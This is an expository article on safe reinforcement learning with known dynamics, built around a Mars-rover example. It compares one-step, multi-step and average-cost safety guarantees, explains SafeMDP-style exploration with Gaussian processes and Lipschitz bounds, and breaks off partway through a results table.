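# Safe reinforcement learning with known dynamics: one-step and multi-step guarantees under random transitions

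## What does it mean for a learning agent to be safe at one step, and over many?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm, either only once it has learned or during learning as well. Researchers use the word "safe" for quite different guarantees. A guarantee may cover only the next action, or everything the agent does until its task ends, and most methods in common use guarantee only that harm stays low on average. The differences are easiest to see when the designer already knows how each action changes the world, which researchers call known dynamics.

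### A rover on a grid

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) measures how useful action a is in state s.

Suppose a rover drives on a map of square cells. Its state is the cell it is in, and its actions are to drive north, south, east or west, or to stay put. On firm ground, the command "east" moves the rover one cell east every time, so the transitions are deterministic. On loose sand, the same command might work nine times in ten and otherwise let the rover slide one cell downhill, so the transitions there are stochastic. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for each cell. Some policies also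 depend on the path so far. The horizon T is the number of steps over which safety matters, say 200 for a day's drive, and it may be infinite.

Safety is measured on its own scale by a function g(s, a), which scores each action in each state. A score at or above a threshold h counts as safe. Suppose the rover tips over on a slope of 30 degrees, and g is 30 minus the slope in degrees. With h = 5, a move up a 22-degree slope scores 8 and is safe, while a move up a 27-degree slope scores 3 and is unsafe. Many authors instead define a set of unsafe states, or score each move 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe.

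### What the agent knows and what it has to find out

The transitions, the hazards and the reward can each be known or unknown, independently of the others. The interesting cases are those where at least one is unknown to the designer. If the designer knows all three, the task is planning, and learning is at most a convenient way to do it.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) consider a rover that knows its deterministic transition rule but not which places are safe. It has to learn this from noisy measurements without ever visiting an unsafe place, and reward plays no part. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and the bad states but not how the agent will behave. The paper studies shields,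 components that block or replace an agent's proposed actions and have to work for whatever policy the agent uses.

A designer who knows the dynamics may still be unable to predict the next state. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) writes the transition as s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ω_t), where the designer knows the function f and the disturbance ω_t is random. For example, the designer of the sand-crossing rover knows that it slides one time in ten, but she can't tell whether it will slide this time.

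The case of known but random transitions is easy to overlook. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) compares the assumptions of five methods, including its own. Two of them assume a fully known, deterministic transition rule, while the other three allow random transitions but assume less knowledge of them.

### Two requirements and a brick wall

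The one-step requirement, also called instantaneous, concerns the present action:

Pr( g(s_t, a_t) ≥ h ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is a small number such as 0.01. The multi-step or long-term requirement concerns every action from now until the horizon:

Pr( g(s_k, a_k) ≥ h for every k from t to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

The multi-step requirement implies the one-step requirement, since "every action" includes the present one. The converse is false because an action that is safe now can lead to a state with no safe actions. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action left.

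At that speed the car covers the last metre in under four hundredths of a second, while braking at about the limit of ordinary tyres (1 g) takes roughly 39 metres. So if the wall is too wide to steer around, the crash became unavoidable 38 metres before the car reached that last metre. Over those 38 metres the car still passes a one-step test with a short time step, because it touches nothing during the step. One metre out, the car is in a dead end, a state that is not itself unsafe but from which no available action is safe. An agent that checks only its present action has no reason to stay out of such states.

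The wall example involves no chance. With known, deterministic transitions, the agent could in principle work out where each action leads and brake in time. Random transitions rule this out because the agent cannot predict which of several states it will have to act from. Small risks at each step also add up.

Some methods assume that the agent knows a safe action in every state, and Wachi and colleagues offer the car as a counterexample. Another approach is to require that each step be safe with probability 1. Every step over a finite horizon is then safe with probability 1, so the one-step and multi-step requirements coincide. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, impose this stricter requirement and show that it can be impossible to meet. They score actions by cost, where lower is better. If the limit at some step is 0.1 and every available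 action costs 0.5, no action is allowed. They therefore assume an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state, and admit that such a stop may be expensive in a hazardous environment. Randomness can also rule out certainty. If disturbances have no upper limit, then for any policy some gust or slide will be large enough to make it unsafe.

### Limits on average harm

Most safe reinforcement learning imposes neither requirement. It gives each step a cost c(s, a), zero if nothing bad happens, and limits the expected total over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish):

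E[ c(s_0, a_0) + … + c(s_T, a_T) ] ≤ d

An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field into seven kinds of constraint and count this one among the most popular. They explain that expected total cost, like expected total reward, is a sum over steps, so an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum and optimise it with ordinary methods. The probability of staying safe throughout does not split into a sum over steps.

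A limit on average cost can still allow individual episodes to exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the paper's budget of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, but one episode in ten reaches four times that budget.

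They also evaluated policies trained with five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, using 100 episodes per training run. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. These figures are slightly weaker evidence against relying on averages than they seem, because in eight of the nine pairings of algorithm and task the mean cost was already over budget. The ninth pairing is clearer evidence, because Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19, which was within the budget, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

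Guaranteeing safety only on average is wrong for some uses. Wachi and colleagues give the example of Mars rovers, where one violation can end the mission, so an average guarantee is of little use to the engineers. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a limit on expected cost can allow a violation in every episode, provided each one is small enough.

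According to the survey, algorithms that limit total cost usually aim to meet that limit after training has converged, and may exceed it before then. Algorithms designed to be safe during training as well mostly impose a constraint at each step.

### From an expected count to a probability

An expected-cost limit can nevertheless deliver the multi-step requirement if it is tight enough. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. N is a whole number, so it is at least 1 whenever anything goes wrong, and therefore

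Pr( N ≥ 1 ) ≤ E[N]

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, then by Markov's inequality the chance of even one unsafe step is at most 1%. Chen and colleagues state the same result in terms of the average fraction of steps that are safe. If a policy keeps this fraction at or above 1 − δ/(T + 1) over an episode of T + 1 steps, it stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. For 200 steps and δ = 0.01, the fraction must be at least 99.995%.

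If each violation counts as 1 against the budget of 25, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of at least one violation by 25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% this way would require a budget of 0.01, which is 2,500 times smaller.

A limit on the expected number of violations implies the same limit on the probability of any violation, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the rover has a 1% chance of sliding into a crater, where it then spends 50 unsafe steps, and is otherwise safe. The probability of any violation is 0.01, but the expected number of violations is 0.5, because every step in the crater counts. The rover therefore meets a 1% limit on the probability but exceeds a limit of 0.01 on the expected count by a factor of 50. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), whose method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement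 Learning* handles both kinds of constraint, also note that a constraint on a suitable cost can imply the probability limit without being equivalent to it.

If the episode ends at the first unsafe step, N is either 0 or 1, so its expectation equals the probability of a violation. The same holds if the state records whether a violation has happened and only the first one counts towards N.

Without such a change, the expected-count limit is cautious and can reduce reward. Chen and colleagues show that the best reward available under the probability limit exceeds the best available under the expected-count limit by at most λδT/(T + 1), provided the agent can represent any policy. The multiplier λ measures how much the reward would increase if the constraint were loosened slightly. A small δ tends to shrink the gap, but λ also depends on δ and is large where safety is hard to achieve.

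*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers limits on the probability that total cost passes a threshold. The policies that satisfy such a limit generally form a non-convex set, which is harder to search, and a small error in the model can make an allowed policy forbidden. Known dynamics help with the second problem, because a designer can compute a policy's risk from the transition probabilities instead of estimating it from episodes that may end badly.

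### Ignorance and randomness

The δ in the two requirements covers two kinds of failure. An agent may fail because it was wrong about the world, but even an agent that was right can fail through unlucky random transitions.

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference between ignorance and randomness with a coin of unknown bias. Each flip narrows the estimate of the bias, but no number of flips makes the next one more predictable than the bias allows. Ignorance of the bias is epistemic uncertainty, which data can reduce. The randomness of the flips is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the process completely.

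*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the boundary between chance and ignorance depends on how the designer describes the situation. If the rover is given a sensor for how loose the sand is, some of what looked like chance becomes something it can measure. Once the designer has fixed the states and the transition rule, the boundary is fixed too. The randomness is in the rule, and anything unknown about the hazards is ignorance.

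A safety guarantee should use separate probabilities for ignorance and randomness. The confidence failure probability Δ is the chance that what the agent learned from data is wrong, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. The risk limit ν is the largest accepted probability, given random transitions, of ever reaching an unsafe state within the horizon. For the sand-crossing rover, a full guarantee would say that the slope map is right with probability at least 1 − Δ and that, if it is right, the chance that the trip ever becomes unsafe is at most ν. With Δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.01, the overall chance that one trip becomes unsafe is at most 0.06.

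The two risks in that sum also matter separately, because they behave differently over repeated trips. A wrong map stays wrong and can wreck every trip made with it, while even with a right map the rover faces a new 1% risk each time it sets out. The remedies differ too. More measurements give a more precise map at the same Δ, but they don't make the rover less likely to slide, and ν has a lower limit. Heck and colleagues write this limit as V_min(s), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. If V_min is 0.03 at the starting state, no policy can achieve ν = 0.01, and the choice is to accept more risk or start somewhere else.

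In the one-step formula, δ is usually Δ alone. The rover knows which cell it is in and has chosen its action, so if g scores that pair, the only way to be wrong is to have g wrong. (If g scores the cell where the rover ends up, chance enters at once.) In the multi-step formula the later states are random as well, and δ may have to cover both. Authors differ in what they use the letter for:

| Work | Transitions | Hazards | What the stated probability covers |
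|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | known, deterministic | unknown | Δ |
| Heck and colleagues | known, stochastic | known | ν |
| Chen and colleagues | unknown, stochastic | known | ν |
| Wachi and colleagues (2024) | unknown, stochastic | unknown | Δ and ν together |

A guarantee of safety "with high probability" can be weaker than it sounds. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that with high probability their agent respects its safety constraint in every training episode. But the constraint limits expected total cost, and the high probability concerns the learning, so a single episode may still exceed the limit, as they acknowledge. Their guarantee is therefore different from the multi-step requirement. If a rover's moves are certain, there is no randomness to limit, so ν can be zero and safety depends entirely on how well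 the agent can infer the hazards from its measurements.

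## How can an agent explore safely when its moves are certain but the hazards are unknown?

Turchetta and colleagues map the hazards with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The rover starts in a small area that its operators know is safe and expands that area outward. It adds a cell only if it has a known safe route back from the cell and its measurements imply that the cell is safe.

### The need for a way back

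Exploration algorithms usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that most physical systems violate this assumption. For example, a helicopter cannot fly home after a crash. They call a policy δ-safe if the agent can return to its home state with probability at least δ (such as 0.98) when its operator recalls it at a random time.

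They prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. Their algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that is easier to check. It first computes a lower bound on the probability of getting home from each state. Then it plans exploration so that the average of this bound over possible recall times, minus an allowance for uncertainty, is at least δ. It repeats both calculations after every step.

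Moldovan and Abbeel tried this on a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre cells. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the entropy of the height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, by 3,214. The constrained explorer reduced it by 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and by 35,975 at δ = 0.70. The safety constraint helped exploration on this terrain because a rover stuck in a crater learns nothing more about the rest of the map.

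The heights in these simulations were unknown to the rover, so it could not predict which moves would work. Turchetta and colleagues put this uncertainty in the safety function instead of the transitions. Their transition rule treats the ground as flat, so every command moves the rover one cell, and an unknown function g scores whether the climb is too steep. The rover can then find a way back by searching a known map, which takes less computation than solving a large planning problem at every step.

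### From measurements to certified cells

The rover gets noisy measurements of g in the cells it visits and must use them to draw conclusions about cells it has not visited. This is possible only if nearby cells have similar scores. SafeMDP expresses this similarity with both a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any group of cells have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(s, s′) gives the covariance between the values at two cells, which is typically high for neighbours and close to zero for distant cells. Suppose the mean is zero before any data arrive, and the rover measures the value y at cell s₁ with noise variance σ_n². The estimate of g at any cell s, and the variance of that estimate, are then

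μ(s) = k(s, s₁) · y / (k(s₁, s₁) + σ_n²)

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, s₁)² / (k(s₁, s₁) + σ_n²)

With more measurements the formulas have the same form, but a matrix takes the place of the denominator. In each round t the algorithm computes a confidence interval for every cell:

μ_{t−1}(s) ± √β_t · σ_{t−1}(s)

A larger β_t makes the intervals wider and the rover more cautious. The algorithm keeps only the overlap of all the intervals it has computed for a cell, so the lower bound l_t(s) never falls and the upper bound u_t(s) never rises.

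Lipschitz continuity limits how fast g can change with distance. There is a constant L such that, for any two cells at distance d(s, s′),

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

This lets the rover use one safe cell to certify others nearby. It certifies cell s if the current safe set has a cell s′ with l_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. Even if g is at its lower bound l_t(s′) at s′ and falls at the maximum rate L on the way to s, g(s) is still at least h.

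A certified cell may still be one the rover should not enter. Let S_t be the set of certified cells and Ŝ_t the smaller set that the rover may enter. A certified cell belongs to Ŝ_t if it is also in two further sets:

- The reach set contains the previous safe set Ŝ_{t−1} and every cell one move away from it.
- The return set also starts from Ŝ_{t−1}. The algorithm adds every certified cell from which one move leads into the set, then does the same with the enlarged set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result contains every certified cell with a way back, however long, through certified cells.

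*Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the two conditions with an island of safe cells that the rover cannot reach because hazards surround it, and a basin of safe cells that the rover cannot leave.

### One round on a line of five cells

Suppose five cells lie in a row, one metre apart, and are scored as before, with g equal to 30 minus the slope in degrees and h = 5. The rover is in cell 2, the only cell it knows to be safe. It can drive left, drive right or stay put, but it knows that if it drops down the ledge from cell 2 to cell 1, it cannot climb back. The slope changes by at most 3 degrees per metre, so L = 3.

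Suppose the Gaussian process has a variance of 100 at every cell and a covariance of 99 between neighbours. The noise variance is 1, and β = 4, so each interval extends two standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The rover measures 14.1 in cell 2. For that cell, the formulas give an estimate of 14.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the interval runs from about 12 to 16. For cell 3, they give an estimate of 13.8 with a standard deviation of 1.7, so the interval runs from 10.4 to 17.3.

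The rover now applies the Lipschitz rule from cell 2, whose lower bound is 12, and checks the other two conditions:

| Cell | Lowest possible score, 12 − 3d | Certified (at least 5)? | Within one move of cell 2? | Certified way back? | May the rover enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | yes | yes | no, because of the ledge | no |
| 2 | 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
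| 4 | 6 | yes | no | yes, through cell 3 | not yet |
| 5 | 3 | no | no | no | no |

The new safe set is cells 2 and 3. The return condition excludes cell 1, although its slope is gentle. The rover could stay there forever without tipping over, so here the condition only prevents it from getting stranded. If the rover could not stay in cell 1 and its only way out were too steep, the condition would also prevent it from being forced onto that slope.

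The rover next chooses where to measure from among the expanders, the cells in the safe set where a high enough reading could certify a new cell. To test whether a cell is an expander, the algorithm sets g there to its upper bound. Only cell 5 is not yet certified. The calculation gives 16 − 9 = 7 from cell 2 and 17.3 − 6 = 11.3 from cell 3. Both exceed 5, so both cells are expanders. SafeMDP picks cell 3 because its interval is wider, so a measurement there removes more uncertainty. The rover drives there by the shortest safe path.

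Suppose it measures 11.9 there, which narrows the interval for cell 3 to between 10.7 and 14.1. In the next round, cell 4 is one move from the safe set and the rover may enter it. The lower bound for cell 5 is 10.7 − 6 = 4.7, which is just too low, so the rover can't enter that cell without another measurement. The rounds continue until no expanders remain or the rover knows g at all of them to within a chosen accuracy ε.

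### Why one confidence event covers every step

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two guarantees both hold for this procedure. The rover never enters an unsafe state, however long it explores. After a finite number of measurements, its safe set also includes every state that any method could safely certify from the same start if it knew g only to within ε. The number of measurements needed grows with the size of the safe region and with 1/ε², and is larger if g can change quickly from place to place.

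The proof assumes a correct Lipschitz constant and a known bound B on a norm that measures how irregular g is relative to the kernel. If either is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) lists both as typical assumptions of the algorithms that SafeMDP descends from. The starting set must also be safe, and the rover must be able to travel between any two of its cells without leaving the set. A single safe cell where the rover can stay put is enough.

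Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, set out the safety argument compactly for a close relative of SafeMDP. Let E be the event that every confidence interval contains the true value, in all cells and all rounds at once. The intervals are wide enough that E has probability at least 1 − δ. Now suppose that E holds and that every cell in the safe set is safe, as is true at the start. The algorithm adds a cell s only if it finds a cell s′ in the set for which l_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) is at least h. Then

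g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

The first inequality follows from Lipschitz continuity and the second from E. So the new cell is safe, and by induction so is every cell the algorithm adds.

Probability enters this argument only once, through E, so the rover's risk does not accumulate from step to step, and the result does not depend on the number of steps. In the notation of the previous section, the confidence failure probability Δ is δ, the risk limit ν is zero and the horizon T is infinite. This is a multi-step guarantee, although the algorithm certifies only individual cells.

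This approach depends on certain moves in two ways. First, the rover always arrives in the cell it chose, so certifying a cell as safe also certifies the move into it. Second, a return path is a fixed list of cells, which the rover could leave if transitions were random. Because the bounds only tighten, a certified cell stays certified, so a return path found in round 10 is still valid in round 500.

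Moldovan and Abbeel argue that a set of "safe states" cannot define safety in general, because the risk also depends on how often the agent visits each state. In their example, two policies use the same state and action, but one is acceptably safe and the other is certain to end in a trap. Their objection does not apply to SafeMDP, because a move that is certain to be safe once is safe however often the rover repeats it.

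All the intervals must be right at once, so Murali and colleagues divide δ equally among the cells, and between the safety and reward functions that their agent learns. On a map of 1,600 cells with δ = 0.05, each interval may then fail with a probability of only about 0.000016. But the width of an interval depends on the square root of the logarithm of the inverse of this probability, so the part of the width due to noise less than doubles compared with an interval for one function at one cell.

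### The first Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin. Over one metre, the algorithm therefore rejected climbs of more than 47 cm, although the rover could manage 58 cm. Only climbing was dangerous, so safety depended on the direction of travel. They therefore added an intermediate state for each move, which let the algorithm score moves the same way it scored locations.

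The map had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting one. The other methods did much worse:

- A rover that checked slopes but not its way back soon got stuck, with no safe path to its next target.
- A rover that checked its way back but not slopes crossed the rim of the crater and then attempted an unsafe move. Its transition rule treated the ground as flat, so every cell seemed to have a way back.
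- A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move, after some exploration.
- A rover with both checks, but which measured the most uncertain safe move instead of choosing among expanders, stayed safe and explored only a small part of the area.

The comparison uses one map, so we can't infer from it how often each method would fail on other maps. It is still a clear example of why the rover needs both checks.

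It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the rover in the experiment was less cautious than the theorem requires. The proof uses

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

where γ_t is the most information that t measurements could give about g. With δ = 0.05, the factor 300 log³(t/δ) is already about 8,000 at the first measurement. If γ_t were 1, the interval would extend at least 90 standard deviations each way, and the rover would hardly ever leave its starting cell. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed β at 2. They write that this choice aims at safety in each iteration and not jointly over all of them, and that Moldovan and Abbeel made the same assumption.

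With β = 2, the interval extends 1.4 standard deviations on each side of the mean. Even if the Gaussian process is exactly right, the true value at a given cell is below the lower bound about 8% of the time. Most of these errors are harmless, because a cell's true value can be below its lower bound and still be well above the threshold. But over 525 iterations, this error rate gives no useful limit on the chance that at least one move is unsafe. The experiment also used the Gaussian process intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. The researchers had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good exploration on this map.

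Fixing β is common practice. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which extends this kind of exploration to random transitions, also recommends a fixed value that is large enough. So the published experiments mostly test a less cautious version of the algorithm than the one in the proofs.

### Safety first, reward second

SafeMDP only maps the safe area, but operators send a rover to Mars to collect something of value. The 2018 algorithm of Wachi and colleagues, SafeExpOpt-MDP, looks for reward while it explores. It plans once as if every uncertain cell were safe and once as if every uncertain cell were unsafe. Where the two plans differ greatly in value, learning whether the uncertain cells are safe could increase the reward, so the rover explores there first. In 100 runs on a simple grid, it collected 77% of the reward available to an agent that knew everything in advance, compared with 70%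 for SafeMDP and 74% for Moldovan and Abbeel's method. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 20 percentage points. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to come close to the best possible reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by separating safety exploration from reward maximisation. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP (for "safe near-optimal"), first enlarges the safe set as SafeMDP does, then stops exploring for safety and maximises reward inside the set. Reward is also unknown, so a second Gaussian process estimates it, and the rover plans as if each cell had the highest reward within its confidence interval. This draws it to cells whose reward is uncertain. If a cell turns out to be poor, its upper bound falls and the rover goes elsewhere. Because the rover stays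 inside the fixed safe set, errors in the reward estimate can reduce the reward it collects but don't make it unsafe.

However, the first stage can take very long, and the rover may spend most of its life mapping slopes where there is nothing worth collecting. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test for stopping early, called ES². It uses the upper bounds on g to construct a larger set of cells that might be safe, just as the lower bounds are used to construct the safe set. The algorithm then solves a hypothetical planning problem. To favour exploration as much as possible, it lets the rover enter any cell in the larger set, and it assigns uncertain cells the highest reward within their intervals and certified cells the lowest. If the best plan still stays inside the certified area, more exploration is not worthwhile and the second stage can begin.

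A variant called P-ES² weights each uncertain cell by the probability that it is safe, instead of assuming it is safe. It usually stops sooner, but the reward guarantee no longer applies. Neither test affects safety, because the rover stays inside the certified set in both stages.

The main theorem concerns the value V of a policy, the total reward it collects when each later step counts for less by a factor γ (the discount factor, unrelated to γ_t above). With high probability, at all but a limited number of steps,

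V(SNO-MDP) ≥ V* − V_max · (Δ_g + Σ_r / R_max)

V* is the best value achievable in the region that the rover can safely learn about from its starting point. R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the value of receiving that reward forever, Δ_g is the probability that the safety confidence bounds fail, and Σ_r shrinks as the rover learns about rewards. A rich site beyond a band of hazards does not count towards V*, since no safe method could reach it. The shortfall never disappears entirely. With Δ_g = 0.05, it can be 5% of V_max even after the rover has learned all the rewards, which can be a large part of V* if high rewards are rare. The theorem for ES² has the same form, but the exceptional steps are those before the early stop.

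Wachi and Sui tested the algorithm on random 20 by 20 grids and on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain with a 25-degree slope limit, again with β fixed at 2. The table gives the rewards on Mars as a share of the reward collected by an agent that knew both functions from the start.

| Method | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
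| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Early stopping accounts for SNO-MDP's lead over SafeExpOpt-MDP. Without it, SNO-MDP collected less reward than its predecessor, despite having the stronger theorem, because the total also reflects reward lost during the long first stage. No method took an unsafe action in either experiment, so the results provide little evidence about which is safest.

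In a later test, Murali and colleagues ran SNO-MDP with ES² on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain with a 29-degree limit, and it violated the safety constraint once while enlarging its safe set. They had set β to 4.1, which is more cautious than the original 2, but they had also changed other settings because they could not reproduce the published results with the original ones. The violation does not contradict the theorem, because this run did not meet its conditions. But it does mean that the absence of violations in the earlier experiments depended partly on how the model was set up.

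CoLSAFE-MDP keeps the reach and return sets but replaces the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. It estimates g at a cell by averaging the measurements taken within a distance λ. Each new measurement only updates running totals for nearby cells, so the computation per measurement stays constant. On the Martian grid, it finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and had no violations. However, an average over nearby cells can differ from the value at the cell itself, so the interval around each estimate always extends at least L · λ each way, however much data the rover collects. The rover therefore expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations.

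Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, certified 1,979 states, nearly three times SNO-MDP's 674. The 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells, because the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. Certifying every safe cell would give CoLSAFE-MDP only about twice SNO-MDP's total.

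## What do these methods assume about the safety function?

SafeMDP's safety proof depends at every stage on information about g that the designer supplies in advance. No method can do entirely without such information. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that an agent with none could only learn which actions are catastrophic by trying them.

### A safe place to start

The proof is by induction, and its base case is that the starting set is safe. If the rover lands on a 28-degree slope, it has broken the 25-degree limit before taking any measurements.

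A mistake about the starting set also persists. SafeMDP sets the lower bound of each starting cell to h before collecting data, and lower bounds never fall. If later measurements put a starting cell's whole interval below h, the new interval does not overlap the old one, and the algorithm has no rule for removing the cell.

Operators can often meet this requirement by surveying the landing site. Some methods rely instead on a fallback action that is always safe. For the rover, staying put is such an action only if its current cell is safe.

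### How fast the score can change

Suppose h = 5 and the rover has established that g is at least 12 in its own cell. The designer believes the slope changes by at most 3 degrees per metre, and so sets L = 3. But in one direction the ground steepens by 5 degrees per metre.

| Distance | Lower bound with L = 3 | Certified? | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 12 | yes | 12 |
| 1 m | 9 | yes | 7 |
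| 2 m | 6 | yes | 2 |
| 3 m | 3 | no | −3 |

The rover certifies the cell two metres away, although the slope there is 28 degrees. It stays upright because of the safety margin, since it tips over only at 30 degrees. If the ground steepened by 7 degrees per metre, the slope in that cell would be 32 degrees and the rover would tip over. With L = 5, it would have certified only the cell one metre away.

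Measuring on the way does not correct the error. Suppose the rover stops in the middle cell and measures a score of 7. From there, the lower bound for the next cell is 7 − 3 = 4, which is too low to certify it. But the rule needs only one safe cell that gives a high enough bound, and the first cell still does. The score fell by 5 in one metre, which proves that L is wrong. SafeMDP does not compare measured changes with L, though a designer could add this check.

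A constant that is too large is safe but can stop exploration. With L = 8, the rover could not certify even the neighbouring cell. A map with finitely many cells always has a valid L, but a single cliff can make even the smallest valid L too large to be useful.

### The norm and the kernel

The constant L is no help unless the confidence intervals contain the true scores. A modern version of the theorem puts g within β standard deviations of its estimate, where

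β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the Gaussian process's assumed noise variance, and K is the matrix of covariances between the measured cells. The first term, B, accounts for the shape of g and must be at least the norm of g. The second term accounts for noise.

This norm is small for functions whose variation matches the kernel's covariances. For example, if two neighbouring cells each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, a function that equals 1 in both cells has a norm of at least 1.03. The norm is at least 4.47 if the function equals 1 in one cell and −1 in the other, because such a sharp change is unlikely under this kernel. If B is smaller than the true norm, the intervals may be too narrow, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the chance of an error is at most δ.

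The kernel also determines how much the rover can infer about other cells from one measurement. In the earlier five-cell example, a covariance of 99 let the rover place the neighbouring cell's score between 10.4 and 17.3. With a covariance of 60, the same measurement gives an interval from −7.7 to 24.4, so the rover can't conclude that the neighbouring cell is safe. If 60 is right and the designer chose 99, the rover's interval is far too narrow.

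The theorem needs g itself to fit the kernel, and a close approximation that fits is not enough. Many common kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but the approximation may have a very large norm. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) allows g to differ from a well-behaved function by up to ε and widens the intervals to compensate. The designer then needs to know ε, and the result limits lost reward but not unsafe actions.

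### Readings that can be trusted tomorrow

SafeMDP needs numerical readings of the safety function g. If the threshold h is 5, a reading of 12 leaves a margin of 7, and the Lipschitz rule converts that margain into a distance within which other cells are certified safe. A sensor that reports only "safe" shows that g is at least h but not by how much, so the rule can't certify any other cell.

The readings must also be repeatable, with errors that average out to zero. If a tilt sensor always reads 3 degrees too low, a 27-degree slope appears as 24 degrees, and more readings narrow the estimate around the wrong value. The designer must know how large the random errors can be. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows a wider range of noise, but still requires knowing the norm of the unknown function.

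Finally, g must not change during exploration. SafeMDP combines old and new intervals as if the ground had not changed, and it never withdraws a certificate. If wind moves a dune onto a certified return path, the rover may plan a route through it. Knowing the maximum rate of change would help. If a slope can steepen by at most half a degree a day, a lower bound of 12 guarantees safety in that cell for 14 days. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) handles change with a kernel over both time and the quantities being tuned, but it needs a norm bound that holds at every iteration.

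### What happens when the width is a guess

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when these assumptions fail in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Bayesian optimisation tunes a machine by trying one setting after another and modelling the results. SafeMDP takes its safety mechanism from SafeOpt, a Bayesian optimisation algorithm that can jump to any setting it has certified as safe.

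They first object that every SafeOpt-type implementation they know of, including the one in SafeMDP's experiments, replaces the theorem's interval width with a heuristic, so the guarantee no longer holds.

They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, for 20 steps per run. Where the theorem set the width, δ was 0.01.

| Interval width | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function |
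|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 2 standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| theorem, with B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
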